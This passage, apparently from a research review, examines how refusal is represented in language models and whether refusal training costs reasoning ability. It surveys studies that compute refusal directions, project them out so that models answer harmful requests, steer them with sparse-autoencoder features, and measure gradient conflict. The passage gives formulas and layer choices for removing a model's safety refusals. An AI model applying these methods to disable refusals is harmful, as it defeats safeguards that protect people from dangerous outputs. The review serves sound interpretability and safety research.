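r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This method, called difference-in-means, averages out much of what varies from prompt to prompt within each set, so r mostly reflects the difference between the two sets.

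At this stage r is only a correlation. Harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, and r could be tracking those differences instead. The researchers therefore intervene on the model in two ways. They add the direction to the residual stream vector x, with a strength α:

x′ = x + α·r

They also project it out, using r̂, which is r scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − (r̂·x)·r̂

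The inner product r̂·x measures how much of x lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts that component. Arditi and colleagues add the direction at one layer but project it out at every layer, so that later layers cannot reintroduce it. The direction controls refusal if adding r makes the model refuse harmless prompts and projecting it out makes the model stop refusing harmful ones.

Projecting out a direction damages other features only to the extent that they overlap with it. Suppose a feature used in reasoning lies along (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection turns the feature into (0.64, −0.48), so it loses 36% of its strength along its original direction. Young's formula for the tax rate also gives 0.36 for this overlap. Real residual streams have many more dimensions, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions have an average squared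 overlap of 1/4,096. Removing one direction should therefore barely affect reasoning unless the overlap is far greater than chance would produce.

### What removal does to benchmark scores

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found a single direction in each model. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

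The researchers then ran capability benchmarks with the direction removed. The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family. ARC consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
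| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, the changes are small, and some are gains and others losses. The clearest exception among the 13 models is Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a reasoning test. Larger Qwen models did not have a similar loss.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of its questions, such as those about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to what models refuse. A good answer often rejects the question's premise, and a model may use part of its refusal machinery to do that. The drop is evidence that refusal and truthful answering overlap, but we can infer little from it about mathematics.

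The side effects are this small only for carefully chosen directions. Every combination of layer and token position yields a candidate, and Arditi and colleagues discarded candidates whose removal changed the model's output on harmless prompts too much. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that in many models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large to pass this test. So a typical refusal direction may not be separate from everything else the model represents, but each of the 13 models contains at least one that mostly is.

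Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for better directions by adjusting a random vector with gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. The loss had three parts: adding the vector should cause refusal, removing it should prevent refusal, and removing it should leave the model's output on harmless prompts unchanged. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, or better, and removing them lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

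| Model | Original | Difference in means removed | Optimized direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Across seven models, the optimized direction avoided about 40% of the drop in TruthfulQA performance on average, and more than 60% in Qwen2.5 14B. A good part of the drop therefore came from the choice of direction rather than from switching refusal off. This is the activation-space counterpart of avoidable interference, although some drop remained in every model.

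### How many directions there are

If several directions can control refusal, then "single" in Arditi and colleagues' title means that one direction is enough to control refusal, not that the model contains only one. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for regions of such directions. They trained a few perpendicular vectors so that any combination of them with non-negative weights would also control refusal. The set of these combinations is called a concept cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because a wider residual stream has more room for distinct directions.

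Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. The researchers found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, removed one, and tracked the other through the layers. Its presence in later layers fell because the layers in between are nonlinear and mixed the two. They therefore set a stricter condition, called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other equally present at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed refusal further, and removing four or more suppressed it more than removing the difference in means alone.

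This weakens any argument about competition based only on angles. A refusal direction perpendicular to every reasoning direction at one layer could still disturb reasoning a few layers later. An overlap may also be harmless if it has no effect on later layers. Young's tax rate is calculated from a single set of directions and accounts for neither possibility.

The difference in means, r, can also mix harmfulness with refusal, because the model usually refuses harmful prompts. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found separate directions for the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). The harmfulness direction was at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction was at a token after the instruction. Changing one had a different effect from changing the other. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model's activations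 still mark the request as harmful.

Recognizing harm and producing a refusal may well overlap with reasoning to different degrees. Recognizing harm requires some understanding of the request, as solving a mathematics problem does, whereas producing a refusal may need little more than a simple on/off signal. The way researchers sort the prompts affects which of the two a direction captures. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same arithmetic as Arditi and colleagues but compares prompts the model refused with those it did not, which ties the direction more closely to the output.

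### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions (their inner product after scaling both to length 1) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

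Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on refusal rates. At the strengths reported, most of them pushed refusal close to 100% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The wording of the refusals varied more. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, and the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

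Removing directions distinguished the categories better. On a pool of harmful prompts that the models normally refused, removing the main safety direction reversed 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma 2. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core. They also report that removing the safety direction leaves 30% to 50% of other kinds of refusal in place but nearly eliminates safety-style refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% reversed in Gemma 2.

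Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared two kinds of refusal using more tightly controlled prompts. They wrote 213 groups of four matching prompts. In each group, one prompt asked about something the model could not know, one asked for something unsafe, and two were near-copies that the model should answer. This matching removes most of the differences in topic and wording that remain when harmful and harmless prompts are simply compared. In all six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal still had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

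A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from activations also detected knowledge refusals with about 80% to 86% accuracy. But a classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

The effect of removing a refusal direction also depends on how the model is being used. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) removes a refusal direction gradually and compares refusals in conversation with refusals to act through a software tool, using the same prompts. In every model where both kinds of refusal break down measurably, the tool refusals disappear when less of the direction has been removed.

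In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested how many dimensions it takes to control refusal reliably. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted an intervention as successful only if it changed the behavior and left the response coherent. For refusals from safety training, one dimension worked nearly as well as five at both causing and preventing them. Several methods of choosing that dimension worked, which is consistent with the finding that many directions can control refusal.

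Wang and colleagues then studied refusal in general contexts, which they produced by instructing the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. In Llama, removing even the five-dimensional subspace hardly reduced these refusals. In Qwen, removal changed them, but when three or five dimensions were removed, the responses also began to lose coherence. The subspaces for safety refusals had little effect on general refusals in either model.

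Some of the difference between the two kinds of refusal may come from the methods used. The safety subspaces came from harmful and harmless prompts, while the general ones came from finished responses, both refusals and compliant answers. Wang and colleagues also removed the subspaces only in the middle third of the layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues used every layer.

Qwen's incoherence suggests that the general subspace contains something the model needs for ordinary writing, a possibility Wang and colleagues also raise. But they didn't test reasoning. They instructed their automatic judge not to mark a response incoherent merely for being wrong or badly reasoned, so a model could lose much of its mathematical ability and still be rated coherent.

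Refusal training mainly targets safety refusals, which are also the refusals that a single direction controls most easily. That makes a large, unavoidable overlap with reasoning less likely. However, many components could still help produce a direction that is easy to control. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) traced which attention and neuron blocks write the refusal direction in four models. Intervening on 28% to 48% of the blocks before the chosen layer reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of intervening on the whole residual stream. A large share of those blocks therefore helps produce this one direction, and they presumably do other work as well.

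### When more refusal lowers scores

The strongest evidence that refusal and reasoning are entangled comes from making a model refuse more. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 24,576 features, with 32 active per token, and read the residual stream after the sixth layer.

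The researchers looked for refusal features among those active while the model refused one harmful request. They set candidates to a high value, checked whether the model refused more often, and chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect. They then held it at 10 or 12 on every input, while the other features kept their normal values. The table gives the results in percent. Both the unsafe and the safe prompts come from WildGuard.

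| Condition | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |

At the higher setting, the model's GSM8K score fell by more than half. O'Brien and colleagues found that the model answered more benchmark questions incorrectly rather than refusing any. On MMLU, for instance, it chose answer C far more often than any other. Scores fell in all the main subject groups, including subjects with nothing sensitive in them. The researchers suggested that refusal features may be more entangled with general ability than earlier work had assumed.

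A control experiment by O'Brien and colleagues weakens that reading. They repeated the procedure with a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, and it could lower benchmark scores even more than the refusal feature did. If holding almost any strong feature at a high value disrupts the model, the lower scores are weak evidence about refusal in particular. They accept this and attribute the losses to the limits of feature steering in general.

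Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar trade-off. At a setting of 2.5, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. The paper also reports a drop on GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.65%, but it gives the same 60.65% for over-refusal on XSTest, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.

The safety instruction in the last row of the table raised refusals by 11 points and GSM8K by one. It also raised over-refusal, and its refusal rate was well short of the 90.7% reached with the feature, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the last 20 points could be gained without hurting performance. Another method, which forces some attention heads to concentrate on the safety instruction, reached 91.6%, but it lowered GSM8K to 69.1%, about as much as holding the feature at 10 did. Both this method and holding the feature fixed intervene on every input, whereas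 a model trained to refuse doesn't need to be in a refusing state while it solves a word problem.

If intervening on every input is the problem, then an intervention that acts only on unsafe inputs should cost less. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested this in models that take images and video as well as text. They began with an ungated version, which multiplies whatever component an activation already has along the refusal direction:

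x′ = x + α·(r̂·x)·r̂

Setting α = −1 in this formula projects the direction out, and positive values amplify it. As α rose toward 3, the models refused more unsafe inputs, then began to refuse safe ones, and finally did worse on a general benchmark. Part of the problem was that image inputs pointed along the refusal direction regardless of their content. At one layer of Gemma 3, steering made the model reject 96.4% of safe images.

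D'Incà and colleagues fixed much of this by averaging the activations for randomly colored images, which have no meaningful content, and subtracting that average. Safe and unsafe images then separated along the refusal direction. They also turned steering off whenever the corrected activation pointed away from refusal, and limited its strength otherwise. The models became substantially safer while keeping their general scores. The apparent entanglement between refusal and vision was largely a constant offset. The evaluation covered safety and visual benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the same correction would preserve Phi-3 Mini's GSM8K scores.

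### Why removal and addition cost different amounts

Removing refusal left most reasoning scores unchanged, while strengthening it could cut them by half. These results come from different models and methods, but both could be true of the same model.

Suppose harmful prompts average 10 along the refusal direction and harmless ones, including mathematics problems, average 2. Projecting the direction out moves a mathematics problem only from 2 to 0. Subtracting the full difference of 8 would bring harmful prompts down to the harmless average of 2, but it would also push the mathematics problem to −6, outside its usual range. Arditi and colleagues compared the two interventions and found that subtraction degraded the model more than projection did. Adding the difference moves the mathematics problem to 10, where harmful requests usually are, and adding more than that moves it outside the range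 the later layers normally receive.

Removing the refusal direction tests whether a model uses it when reasoning. For most of the chat models and benchmarks in these studies, the model seems to use it very little. Adding the direction tests whether the model can still reason while the direction is strongly active, and often it can't. Neither condition resembles a well-trained model working on a mathematics problem, where the direction is present but weak.

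A small drop in reasoning scores after a direction is removed can also be misleading. If a second direction carries the same information, removing the first will leave the score unchanged even though the model normally uses both. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions in one model, and the directions used for reasoning may be similarly redundant.

### What a finished model cannot reveal about its training

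The safety tax is the difference in a model's performance before and after refusal training, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared finished chat models with the same models after removing the refusal direction. Suppose refusal training lowers a model's mathematics score from 80% to 70%, and removing the refusal direction leaves it at 70%. The removal doesn't lower the score further, but it doesn't recover the ten points lost in training either. Training changed weights throughout the network, and deleting one direction from the activations doesn't undo those changes.

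The experiment counts against one explanation of the tax, that an active refusal direction holds back the models' reasoning. If it did, removing it should have raised their scores. GSM8K scores rose slightly in some models and fell in others, so removing the direction did not generally restore any reasoning ability these chat models may have lost during refusal training. Reasoning models might behave differently, because their refusals can form during a long chain of thought.

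Arditi and colleagues also looked at base models, which have not yet had chat or safety training. The refusal direction taken from a chat model already separated harmful from harmless prompts in its base model. Refusal training may therefore need to do little more than connect an existing representation to a new response. Competition with the representations used for reasoning would then matter less, because training would not need to add a new representation. But making the connection might still disturb other things in the model.

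Son and colleagues came across an example of such a disturbance while preparing their models. They trained each model to refuse both unsafe requests and questions beyond its knowledge, and tried both orders. Training on safety first and knowledge second substantially reduced general ability, measured by benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K. The opposite order taught both kinds of refusal and largely preserved general ability.

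## How reasoning models decide to refuse

A chat model starts its answer straight after the prompt, so it has to decide whether to refuse before it writes a word. A reasoning model can decide at any point in its chain of thought. If it does so with the same steps it uses to solve problems, removing refusal might reduce its problem-solving ability more than it did for the chat models.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested this on four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. R1-7B and R1-8B were trained to reason by imitating about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, and their developers document no safety training. Qwen3-8B learned from a larger Qwen3 model. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers.

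### Where the decision forms

The researchers collected 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. For each one, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. A grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If a model had decided before it began to think, the choice of chain should not affect the score. The table compares the average standard deviation across all 25 answers to a prompt with the average across the five answers from a single chain.

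| Model | Mean score | Spread across all answers to a prompt | Spread within one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because even if the 25 answers were put into groups of five at random, the average spread within a group would be smaller than the overall spread. That can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, whose spread almost vanished, or for some individual prompts. For example, when R1-8B was asked to teach identity theft, its five chains led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation among the ten answers that followed each chain.

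For each model, the researchers then took 32 prompts for which the chain decided the outcome. They cut each chain off after every sentence and let the model finish ten times from each cut. In R1-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome, while in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome became fixed more gradually.

Whether R1-8B refused depended heavily on the wording of its first sentence. On the identity theft prompt, it nearly always refused when its chain of thought opened by noting that someone was asking for this. Two chains that opened with the model trying to work out how someone could do it averaged 0.98 and 0.87. The same openings had similar effects in R1-7B, which had the same teacher. R1-8B seems to have learned one routine for replying to a user and another for solving a problem, with the opening sentence selecting between them. Its refusals can therefore depend on the chain of thought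 without involving much reasoning.

### Refusal in the text and in the activations

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the written chain of thought and the activations. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-8B normally refused, subtracted a difference-in-means refusal direction from the model's activations, and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

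| Chain of thought | Refusal direction subtracted | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten during the intervention | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten during the intervention | No | 48% |

A chain of thought that argues for refusal can keep the model refusing even after the intervention to suppress refusal, presumably because the model rereads the chain as it writes the answer. Likewise, a compliant chain can make an unmodified model comply. An intervention that fails while the original chain is in place may therefore still have targeted the right direction. The experiment covered one model and did not test its mathematical ability.

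In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from activations throughout the reasoning chain. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score stayed high during the thinking, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Switching off 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, cut harmful answers to below 10%. The classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, so it may partly detect harm rather than an intention to refuse. If so, the models still detected the harm but did not refuse.

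*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related attention pattern in Qwen3-4B. With thinking turned off, the model's input contains an empty thinking block. Certain attention heads attend strongly to that block as the model begins to answer a harmful request, but with thinking on they attend to a different token. Switching these heads off lowered a measure of refusal more than switching off random heads did. Their attention to the empty block may be one reason Qwen3 models refuse more with thinking off.

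### What removing the direction costs

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model by comparing prompts it consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. They computed the "prompt direction" from activations averaged over the template tokens at the end of the prompt, and the "chain direction" from activations averaged over the whole chain of thought. The researchers projected each direction out of the activations at every layer and token.

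The table shows the share of 487 test prompts that each model refused, before and after. The last two columns give mean compliance scores on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused.

| Model | Refused before | Refused, prompt direction removed | Refused, chain direction removed | Score, prompt direction removed | Score, chain direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
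| R1-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Removal ended most refusals on the full test set, but the researchers still judged it less reliable than in chat models, and the results on the 24 stubborn prompts show why. Some of the shortfall on those prompts came from unfinished outputs rather than refusals. With the prompt direction removed, 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs never finished and were scored as zero. All the finished outputs scored highly.

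The researchers then removed the chain direction and tested the models on three harmless reasoning benchmarks: AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and BBEH Mini, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smallest losses there could reflect just one or two answers. But the losses are larger and more consistent than those Arditi and colleagues found in chat models.

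The two studies also chose their directions differently. Arditi and colleagues screened out directions with large side effects on harmless prompts, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the layer that produced the most compliance while keeping most outputs coherent and complete. A direction that damages mathematics could pass the second test, so some of the extra damage may come from how the direction was chosen.

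### Three explanations for the lost points

Refusal and problem-solving may share the same steps. To judge a request, a model may have to work out what the user wants, consider consequences and choose between options, and it may do the same on a geometry problem. If so, any intervention that stopped refusals would also harm reasoning, however carefully researchers chose it.

Another possibility is that the direction mixes the decision to refuse with what the chain is about. Chains that end in refusal tend to discuss the user and the rules, whereas chains that end in compliance work on the task. The difference between their average activations would include that contrast, so removing the direction could disturb the model's state when it works on any task. R1-8B's opening sentences make this plausible. Son and colleagues also found that adding different refusal directions changed the reasons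 a model gave for refusing, so a direction can carry more than the decision itself.

The damage may also come from small errors that build up over a long output and have little to do with refusal. Suppose an intervention gives each sentence a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal mistake. A five-sentence answer would fail about 0.5% of the time, but a chain of 200 sentences would fail about 18%. The problem would hardly show up on benchmarks that need only short answers.

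Researchers could test for accumulated errors by removing a different direction, but it should account for as much of the activations as the refusal direction does. A random direction may account for much less, because it overlaps very little with most activations. The difference between activations on two unrelated topics might work. If removing that direction lowers reasoning scores just as much, the loss is not specific to refusal. Researchers could also remove the refusal direction during only part of the chain of thought and check whether the loss grows with the length of that part.

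If intervening on the refusal direction damages reasoning but intervening on other directions does not, the next step is to search for a better refusal direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in chat models. Finding one that stops refusals and leaves reasoning intact would show that the original direction mixed refusal with reasoning. Repeated failure to find one would be evidence that refusal and reasoning share some of the same steps.

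*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports no random-direction control. *EmoRSS* (2026) finds that a refusal direction changes refusals more than random directions do, but that comparison concerns refusal rather than reasoning. Removing the chain direction, the one used in the benchmark tests, raised GPT-OSS-20B's share of unfinished outputs on harmful prompts only from 2.4% to 4.1%. Endless loops are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss, but subtler accumulated errors could.

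### Neurons that refusal and mathematics share

Yan and colleagues tested whether refusal and reasoning share neurons. They slightly reworded harmful requests so that the model would be sure to refuse, then picked out the neurons whose activations rose most between the two versions. Setting those neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average and lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2.2 points and mathematics accuracy by 7.3 points.

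The extra 11 points of lost accuracy are the most direct evidence in this work that refusal and mathematics use some of the same parts of the model. But the selection favors neurons that can be strongly active, and silencing those may disturb a model more than silencing typical ones. A fairer control would silence equally active neurons, perhaps ones selected for an unrelated skill such as translation.

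Yan and colleagues also studied what happens to these neurons when a model trains on mathematics, which often makes it less safe. They measured how far activations shrank on harmful requests (S) and grew on mathematics problems (M), and combined the two in a score called reciprocal activation shift:

RAS = 2·S·M / (S + M)

The score is the harmonic mean of S and M, so it is high only when both are high. If S and M are both 0.25, the score is 0.25, but if they are 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.16. The researchers interpret a high score as entanglement between safety and reasoning. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful answers. The average correlation over four models was 0.65, compared with 0.06 when the score was computed on random neurons.

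The score is weaker evidence of entanglement than these correlations suggest. S averages over neurons that shrank on harmful requests and M over neurons that grew on mathematics, and the two groups need not overlap. M alone had an average correlation of 0.54, while S alone had 0.08, so most of the predictive power comes from the growth on mathematics. Each model's checkpoints also come from a single training run, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

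A different experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that much of the loss of safety is avoidable. They wrote two versions of the worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems, one with lazy habits, such as looking for easy confirmation or following instructions only in part, and one without them. Training on the lazy solutions raised Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers by 22.2 points, while training on the careful ones lowered it by 5.7 points. Training on the careful solutions made five of eight models safer, but it raised Mixtral-8x7B's rate by 29.2 points.

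Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tested how widely the effect occurs by looking for models that became less safe after reasoning training while their reasoning scores didn't fall. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B met that criterion, with harmful answers rising from 10.0% to 20.3% and from 13.3% to 25.3% respectively. Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B did not. Ministral, for example, got much worse at reasoning without becoming more harmful. The study didn't repeat the neuron measurements, so it doesn't test the mechanism.

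In the two affected models, Zhu and colleagues compared two directions, one separating refusal from compliance and the other separating correct from incorrect solutions. The directions were slightly opposed through the middle and later layers, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.13. Young's formula gives a tax rate of only about 0.017 for that overlap. After training, the models still recognized harmful requests almost perfectly but no longer reliably refused them.

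The researchers then repeated the reasoning training with a penalty on movement along the safety direction. Harmful answers returned to 10.0% in the smaller model and fell to 11.3% in the larger one. GPQA scores were three to four points lower than after training without the penalty, but the larger model's AIME 2024 score rose from 10.8% to 15.0%. Most of the loss of safety was therefore avoidable, though avoiding it may have slightly reduced performance on science questions. In the larger model, the penalty worked partly by making long chains of thought less common, so it may have changed how the model reasons as well as its internal representations.

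*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1-7B and R1-8B became clearly safer after the removal of weights that mattered for reasoning data but not for safety data. If refusal depended on those weights, removing them should have made the models refuse less. Removing 20% of neurons at random had almost no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that active reasoning masks a safety mechanism that is still there. The result also fits a simpler account, in which the pruned models think less and fall back on short refusals, as R1-7B does when it is given an empty thought.

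Li and colleagues found a trade-off between safety and reasoning even without changing any weights. Adding safety instructions or examples to R1-8B's prompts cut harmful answers on one benchmark from 33% to between 17% and 27%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 88% to between 75% and 81%. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, a safety instruction slightly raised Phi-3 Mini's GSM8K score, so the drop in accuracy depends on the model or the wording.

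### When refusal depends on reasoning

Reasoning can also help a model refuse, but Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that ordinary chat models make little use of reasoning when refusing. They switched off attention heads they had identified as important for reasoning in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B. Classifiers applied to the models' activations then distinguished true answers from false ones at about chance level, down from just over 60% accuracy, but still distinguished harmful prompts from safe ones almost perfectly. This evidence is limited because the heads came from early layers, where the true-or-false classifiers were already near chance, and because a model can recognize a harmful prompt without refusing it.

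Hu and colleagues then trained the base model Llama-2-7B to reason step by step about why a request is harmful. Attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time on average, compared with 26.0% after ordinary safety training, while general scores were nearly equal (44.1% and 43.8%). Switching off the reasoning heads in the trained model could test whether the new refusals depend on reasoning.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, ran a similar test on two reasoning models. They looked for neurons in the attention layers that ranked high for their effect on answers to harmful requests when thinking was on, but lower when it was off. Disabling them raised the rate of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 15.5% to 31.1%, and on Gemma4-12B from 7.9% to 51.8%. Disabling matched random neurons raised the rates only to 15.9% and 9.4%. Both models therefore seem to need these neurons to turn safety reasoning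 into a refusal.

When the researchers selected these neurons from the top 3%, disabling them barely changed Gemma4-12B's score on grade-school mathematics in several languages. When they widened the selection to the top 5%, the score fell from about 92% to 84%. Refusal can thus draw on a chain of thought through neurons that arithmetic hardly needs, but a slightly broader intervention also disables some that arithmetic relies on.

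Training only the selected neurons, with a reward for answers that agreed with the model's own safety reasoning, made both models safer. Qwen3-8B's average mathematics score also rose, from 85.0% to 89.2%. But its accuracy fell slightly in English, from 96.8% to 96.4%, and rose in Korean, from 76.0% to 82.4%, so the gain may reflect better handling of languages other than English more than better mathematics.

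## Measuring conflict between safety and reasoning gradients

Experiments on activations show how a finished model works, but the safety tax arises during training. If a training step that teaches refusal also damages reasoning, the gradients of the refusal and reasoning losses should show it.

### From a training step to a change in reasoning

Let g_s be the gradient of the refusal loss and g_r the gradient of a reasoning loss, such as the loss on worked solutions to mathematics problems. A refusal step of size η changes the weights by −η·g_s. Putting this change into the approximation that Sun and colleagues use gives

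change in reasoning loss ≈ −η·⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is the inner product of the gradients. If it is positive, the refusal step also improves reasoning. If it is negative, the reasoning loss rises, and this case is called gradient conflict. With η = 0.01 and an inner product of −2, the reasoning loss rises by about 0.02.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, derive the same expression for a model that trains on refusals and reasoning problems together. They also bound what the approximation leaves out. For a refusal step alone, their argument gives

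change in reasoning loss ≤ −η·⟨g_s, g_r⟩ + (L/2)·η²·‖g_s‖²

Here ‖g_s‖ is the length of the refusal gradient, and L is an upper bound on how fast the reasoning gradient changes as the weights move. The second term reflects the curvature of the reasoning loss and matters most when steps are large or the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. An inner product of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will still reason well after a whole training run.

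Measurements taken before refusal training can miss a conflict for a related reason. A well-trained reasoning model is near a minimum of its reasoning loss, where the gradient is close to zero. In the two-weight example from the first section, the output on the reasoning prompt (1, 0) was supposed to stay the same. The reasoning loss starts at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, and so is the inner product with the refusal gradient. A step of length 0.1 along the harmful input (0.6, 0.8) then raises the reasoning output by 0.06. The conflict becomes measurable only after this unwanted change, when the reasoning loss has a nonzero gradient whose cosine similarity with the refusal gradient is −0.6.

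The optimizer can also change whether a safety update helps or harms reasoning. Most language models are trained with a version of Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Suppose the safety gradient g_s is (4, 1) and the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, −2). Their inner product is 2, so a plain gradient step on safety would improve reasoning. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, as if g_s were (1, 1). The inner product with g_r is then −1, so the step would harm reasoning.

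### Activations and error signals

For a single layer, the inner product splits into two factors. A linear layer multiplies a vector of activations, a, by a matrix of weights. Training also computes an error signal, δ, which lists how fast the loss rises as each of the layer's outputs rises. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is δᵢ·aⱼ. For one token of a refusal example and one token of a reasoning example, multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives

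⟨g_s, g_r⟩ = (a_s · a_r) × (δ_s · δ_r)

The first factor is the overlap between the activations, and the second is the overlap between the error signals. The table applies this to a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The refusal example has activations (0.6, 0.8) and error signal (−1, 0), so its loss falls as the first output rises. The step size is 0.1.

| Reasoning activations | Reasoning error signal | Activation overlap | Error overlap | Change in reasoning loss |
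|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −1 | +0.06 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
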